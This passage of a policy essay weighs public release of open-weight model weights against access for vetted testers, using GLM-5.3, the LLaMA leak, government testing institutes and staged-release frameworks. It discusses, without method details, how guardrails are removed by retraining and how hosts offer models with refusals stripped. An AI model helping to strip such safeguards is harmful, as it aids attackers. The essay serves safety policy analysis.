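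Guardrail removal accounts for less of the added risk than the $1,200 figure might suggest, because an attacker could often get help from the unaltered GLM-5.3. Irregular met no refusals from it, and The Next Web reports that SaferAI found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set. A patient attacker could probably have used most of GLM-5.3's hacking ability even if nobody had published a way to remove refusals.

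The cost of running GLM-5.3 is still an obstacle because the model needs data-centre hardware. But attackers can rent that hardware, and some may not need to. SC Media reports that Abliteration.ai offers a version of GLM-5.3 without guardrails through a web browser. Like any host, the company can in principle ban abusers, but that is hard without robust identity checks.

The same release helps defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Trusted users of Mythos Preview had already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and people outside that programme can now search their own systems with GLM-5.3. Whether the release does more good than harm depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find it, write a fix and get users to install it.

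## Public release compared with access for approved testers

Retraining a model to measure how well its refusals hold up is a legitimate use of its weights. That doesn't justify giving the weights to everyone, because criminals can use them too. Biologists have good reasons to study dangerous viruses, but laboratories don't give samples to anyone who asks. Anyone who defends publishing weights for security testing has to show that it leads to better testing than giving access only to approved testers, and that the improvement is worth the extra misuse.

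### A way to make the comparison

The comparison below is a device for organising the argument here, and nobody has measured its terms. Let *T* be the value of the testing that an arrangement makes possible, and *M* the harm from misuse under it. Judged on security testing alone, public release is better than vetted access only if:

T(public) − T(vetted) > M(public) − M(vetted)

Suppose testers would find 50 serious weaknesses in a published model, and approved testers would have found 40 of them without publication. Publication then adds ten findings, so crediting it with all 50 overstates its benefit fivefold. The risk side of the comparison should likewise include only the risk that publication adds.

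Only findings made before release can lead a developer to keep the weights private, so 40 of them may do more good than 50 made later.

A developer may also have reasons to publish that are unrelated to testing, such as letting customers keep their data on their own machines. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance cited lower costs as part of its case for preserving that access when it appealed to American lawmakers in December. Such benefits could justify publication even if the testing benefit did not.

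### Six alternatives to public release

Developers have several ways to let in some testers without publishing weights to everyone at once.

| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they can do | Who can refuse | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download gate | People who accept the terms or give their details | Any test, on their own copy | The developer or the hosting site | Someone re-uploads the file without the gate |
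| Research-only licence | Researchers who apply and get approval | Any test, on their own copy, but no commercial use | The developer | A recipient leaks the file |
| Remote white-box access | Testers the developer accepts | Run programs on the model's internals without copying the weights | The developer, for each tester and possibly each request | The developer blocks a test or never builds the service |
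| Access for government institutes or auditors | A few official or contracted teams | Whatever the agreement allows, up to holding the weights | The developer, and sometimes a government | Officials suppress results or keep a team out |
| Staged release | Chosen testers first, everyone later | Often limited tests at first, any test after publication | The developer, until it publishes | The early stage is too short, or its results change nothing |
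| Vetted access to a hosted model | Approved organisations | Question a model that has fewer restrictions | The developer, at any time | Testers can't examine the internals, or the developer excludes them |

A download gate is a small burden for honest testers, since they get a full copy once they pass it. However, it controls only the page where the developer offers the file. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions on a model's use don't reliably survive when people re-upload altered versions. A developer who uses a gate can learn who took the first copies, but not who has the later ones.

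Encryption might eventually let a developer control copies of a model after people download them. Tse's group describes early work on models that a user could run or modify only after authorised decryption, possibly with the keys managed on the processor. Nobody has demonstrated this on a model as large as today's leading ones. Testers would need permission to retrain the model as well as run it, or the encryption would prevent some of the most informative tests.

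### Meta's research-only release of LLaMA

When Meta announced its LLaMA family of language models in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. In early March someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another without a central server.

In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) accused a project on GitHub of hosting the model or helping people download it. The company that sent the notice for Meta had reviewed some of the copies other users had made of the project, and alleged that all or most of the copies infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, but it could not remove the torrent or the copies on people's computers. Henderson and Lemley recount that Meta eventually gave up sending such complaints.

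Meta's approved access worked well for the researchers who received it. They had the weights on their own machines and could run any test that a public release would have allowed. Meta could decide whom to approve, but it couldn't stop a recipient from passing on a copy.

The leak produced a worse result than either public release or successful vetting. Anyone willing to ignore the licence could get the model, so the opportunities for misuse, and with them *M*, rose almost to the level of a public release. *T* rose much less, because a university researcher without approval still had good reason to avoid a leaked file, particularly while Meta was sending copyright notices. LLaMA was far weaker than current open-weight models, so the case shows how vetting can fail but not how much harm the leak of a stronger model would do.

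Later in 2023, Meta released Llama 2 much more widely. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* calls this a shift in the company's strategy, though critics still objected to the limits on commercial use and the missing training data.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold the weights. Suppose each approved tester has an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, whether deliberately or through poor security. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2% with 20 testers and about 63% with 1,000. A developer that hands out copies therefore has to choose between a small group that can probably keep the weights private and a large one with more of the variety that makes public testing useful.

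### Access without a copy

Remote white-box access, which Casper and colleagues proposed as a substitute for handing over weights, largely avoids this choice because the weights stay on the developer's servers. If a tester's password is stolen, the developer can cancel it, which isn't possible with a stolen copy of the weights. The developer could also admit many testers without distributing copies, although it would still have to screen their programs for attempts to extract the weights.

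The main obstacle is that the developer controls the service and can turn down a critic, block a particular experiment or never offer the service at all. A public institution could run the servers instead and decide whom to admit. This would give testers more independence, but the developer would have to trust the institution to protect the weights.

Vetted access to a hosted model is easier to provide, and developers already provide it. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and CAISI has tested several American models with their external filters off. This arrangement suits testers who want to know what a model can do or need it to examine other software. But testers can't retrain a hosted model or measure how well its refusals would survive retraining, so hosted access is a poor substitute for the weights when testing whether a developer can safely publish them.

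Hosting a model lets its provider watch for misuse. According to CBS News, Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. The discovery depended partly on Anthropic running the model itself. The same monitoring may deter testers who don't want the developer to see unfinished work.

### Government institutes and auditors

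Official testers can have staff, computing power and security that few universities can match. They could also hold a model's weights without publishing them. But parties other than the developer could then also obstruct the testing.

In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally and has since resumed publishing, including a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute. The June instruction still shows that a government can withhold its own testers' findings from the public. A university team that has downloaded the weights doesn't need those officials' approval to publish.

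A government can also interfere with another country's testers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. An American official said the government wanted to protect American systems first. Anthropic did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and said that only a group of American organisations had access.

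The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But although the British institute is one of the best-resourced official testers in the world, it lost early access to another leading model for reasons unrelated to its competence. A less prominent institute or a small non-profit would have even less influence over such a decision.

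Private auditors can also depend on the developer for permission to publish. METR, for example, reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss under an agreement that let OpenAI approve the text of the review. An auditor with the necessary skill and access may still not be free to report everything it learns.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer lets a small group test a model before making it more widely available. Testers get time to report problems, and users eventually get the weights. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai broadened access through its service and finally published the weights.

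Z.ai waited two weeks and Moonshot planned 11 days for Kimi K3, both shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. Z.ai's partners may have started before the public launch, however. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the British and American institutes could run, so more time alone would not have been enough.

Anthropic's later tests showed that releasing GLM-5.3 in stages had not produced guardrails that held. The early stage may still have helped in other ways, such as by letting partners find and fix flaws in their own software. To judge whether the early stage worked, outsiders would need to know what the partners found and whether any result could have persuaded Z.ai to withhold the weights.

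The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain with American AI companies, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Testers would know when to expect a model and could prepare for it. The proposal would work as a safeguard only if evaluators could fail a model without pressure to keep to the schedule. The institute says the range of suitable models may be narrow, because they would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish.

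### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The companies that defended open weights in July 2026 were mainly trying to prevent a ban. The launch of Kimi K3 prompted their campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration had been considering action against open models. Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July. It had 77 signatories when Amodei replied three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

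The signatories' best argument is that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If a few companies hold all the advanced models, an undetected weakness in one model could affect a large part of the economy. A broad community with access to the weights could look for such weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as programmers have done for open-source software.

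The companies concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they compare open weights with a ban and with relying only on closed models, and don't discuss giving the weights to approved testers. Their argument is a good reason to let outsiders examine models in depth, but it doesn't show that everyone needs a copy. Many of the signatories also sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models.

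In his reply, which Anthropic published, Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models as a category. He calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and argues that preventing American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. But he disputes the letter's claim that broad access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

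That example shows a weakness in the testing argument for public release. Outsiders might discover that a published model gives such help, but reporting it would not remove the existing copies or produce a vaccine. Testing for threats of this kind is therefore far more useful before release than after.

Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He would use the results to judge whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He acknowledges that the tests would have to be global to be effective, and suggests that China might cooperate to prevent biological attacks. Until it does, an American requirement could delay American open models without affecting a Chinese developer that publishes its weights at home. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and could benefit from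 rules that slow down open ones, although he denies that this is his aim.

The programmer who blogs as antirez objected that Amodei was wrong about where the main danger lies. He expects the first serious AI incident to happen inside a leading laboratory, perhaps while its staff are testing a new model, and considers open weights the mildest of the risks. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, which he cites, gives this some support. But the risk of an accident inside a laboratory is mainly a reason to give outsiders access to unreleased models, and publishing other models' weights would do little to prevent one.

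### Proposals for deciding model by model

The International AI Safety Report 2026 supports neither universal publication nor a general ban. Tse and colleagues cite it for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, and for recommending that developers give auditors full access before release and then release models to progressively larger groups. The report also raises OpenAI's concern that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Its approach treats a small research model differently from one that can build cyberattacks, but someone still has to decide in each case whether the benefits are large enough.

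Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, propose a tiered system in an opinion piece for Transformer, with stricter conditions before release for the most advanced models. Some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes. The three argue that one serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether, so people who value openness have a reason to accept limits on the most dangerous releases.

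They compare verified access to the rules for medical databases and admit that applying the principle to AI would need careful new design. The comparison fits remote access better than downloads. A hospital can cut off a researcher who queries data on its servers, but a developer can't take back weights that a verified user has saved. Their proposal also depends on a credible body to set the tiers. If developers set the tiers, they will still decide alone whether a model is safe enough to publish, which is the problem the proposal is meant to solve.

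Tse's group published its risk management framework in November 2026. Its authors are five people at Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and three at Z.ai. They sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the guardrails, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates whether to publish.
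- In the red zone, the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set the danger threshold lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Developers can choose who uses a hosted model, but not who uses published weights. They also want developers to consider how well a society could withstand the harm, so the same model could become acceptable once defences have improved.

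The framework gives developers a more useful choice than publishing or keeping everything secret, and it assigns vetted testing to cases where the risk is uncertain. But it is voluntary, and developers must make an overall judgement from its four main considerations (the setting, the possible attackers, the model's abilities and society's defences), so two developers could apply it honestly and put the same model in different zones. Z.ai would be classifying its own products, and it could lose users if it classified one as yellow. An outside evaluator with the power to delay publication would make the zones more credible.

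### What the US government currently does

A White House official told Reuters on 24 November 2026 that the administration's policy had been "strong support" for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, which carried the story, also repeated press reports that officials had told developers over the summer that these models would not go through the government's voluntary tests before release.

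The tests come from an executive order that President Trump signed in June. Developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release, and officials then measure its hacking abilities with classified benchmarks, according to the Russian-language article *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026). The order does not allow this process to be treated as a mandatory licence. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September.

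Officials announced the exemption to AI companies in a closed meeting on 4 August, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Eight days later, Wired reported that the White House planned to include open models in the tests once they matched the most advanced closed ones. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) also covered the plan. The November report contains no sign that the White House carried it out.

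Leaving open models out is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a check before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. The administration has other reasons. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. A voluntary American programme also couldn't compel Moonshot or Z.ai to take part, though it could include American developers of open models.

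The government still tests some open-weight models despite the exemption. CAISI downloaded and tested GLM-5.2 after Z.ai published it. The government can use such tests to warn users and inform policy, but they come too late to influence the release.

US policymakers are less welcoming to Chinese models. The administration is considering whether to require American companies to disclose when they use them, according to the November report. The Republican chairs of two House committees want to go further and bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Unless such a ban exempted evaluation, it could stop contractors from testing the models that worry the government most. The chairs also want American developers of open-weight models to have more computing power. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) similarly argues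 for making safer American open models a national priority, since most of the capable open models are now Chinese.

### What publication adds to testing

Publishing weights helps testing most when the developer would not have chosen the tester. Moonshot never answered Mindgard's report on Kimi, so it probably would not have approved the firm in advance. DeepSeek would have had little reason to approve an American government body that planned to measure how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Approved testers could still be independent if someone other than the developer chose them, but Chinese and American companies would both have to trust whoever did.

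Publication also attracts more people with more varied skills. R Street Institute argues that flaws in closed systems may go unnoticed for longer because fewer people work on those systems. OpenAI's contest drew thousands of participants, far more than a typical vetting programme could assess individually. Speakers of languages that few approved testers know might also notice failures that others would miss. But having many testers doesn't guarantee security. R Street Institute describes how, in 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in Ray, a widely used open-source program for AI work, and exposed thousands of companies.

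Much of this variety is available without publishing the most dangerous models. OpenAI's contest and the main TamperBench experiment both used small models. Researchers can develop methods on models like these, then apply them to a more capable one through vetted access, if that access is deep enough for those methods.

There is a case for starting with vetted access, because a developer can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are public. Waiting is most valuable when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is and a few weeks of testing could settle the question. The risk for testers is that a temporary restriction becomes permanent. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading American laboratories don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. A fixed date for reviewing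 the restriction would reduce the risk of it becoming permanent.

Poorer institutions gain a great deal from small published models, which they can run without a contract or an application. They gain much less from models too large for them to run, and remote access to those models could serve them better. An approval process might still favour well-known universities in rich countries. It can also exclude capable testers by nationality, as the restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations shows. The July letter's signatories ask policymakers to expand researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared evaluation tools. Both would help poorer testers, whether models are released publicly or only to approved testers.

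Whether public release is better than access for approved testers depends on the model. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b added little to the biological help available from other open models. If that is right, even a modest gain in testing could justify publishing it. GLM-5.3 added much more to the hacking ability people could already download. Irregular and Anthropic learned a lot by testing it after publication, but Z.ai could have given them access beforehand, when their findings might have changed the release. Z.ai may not have wanted to give an American competitor access, so an independent body would need to choose the testers. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3 to search their own software for vulnerabilities, but that is a separate argument for publishing it, and security testing of the model itself adds little to that argument.
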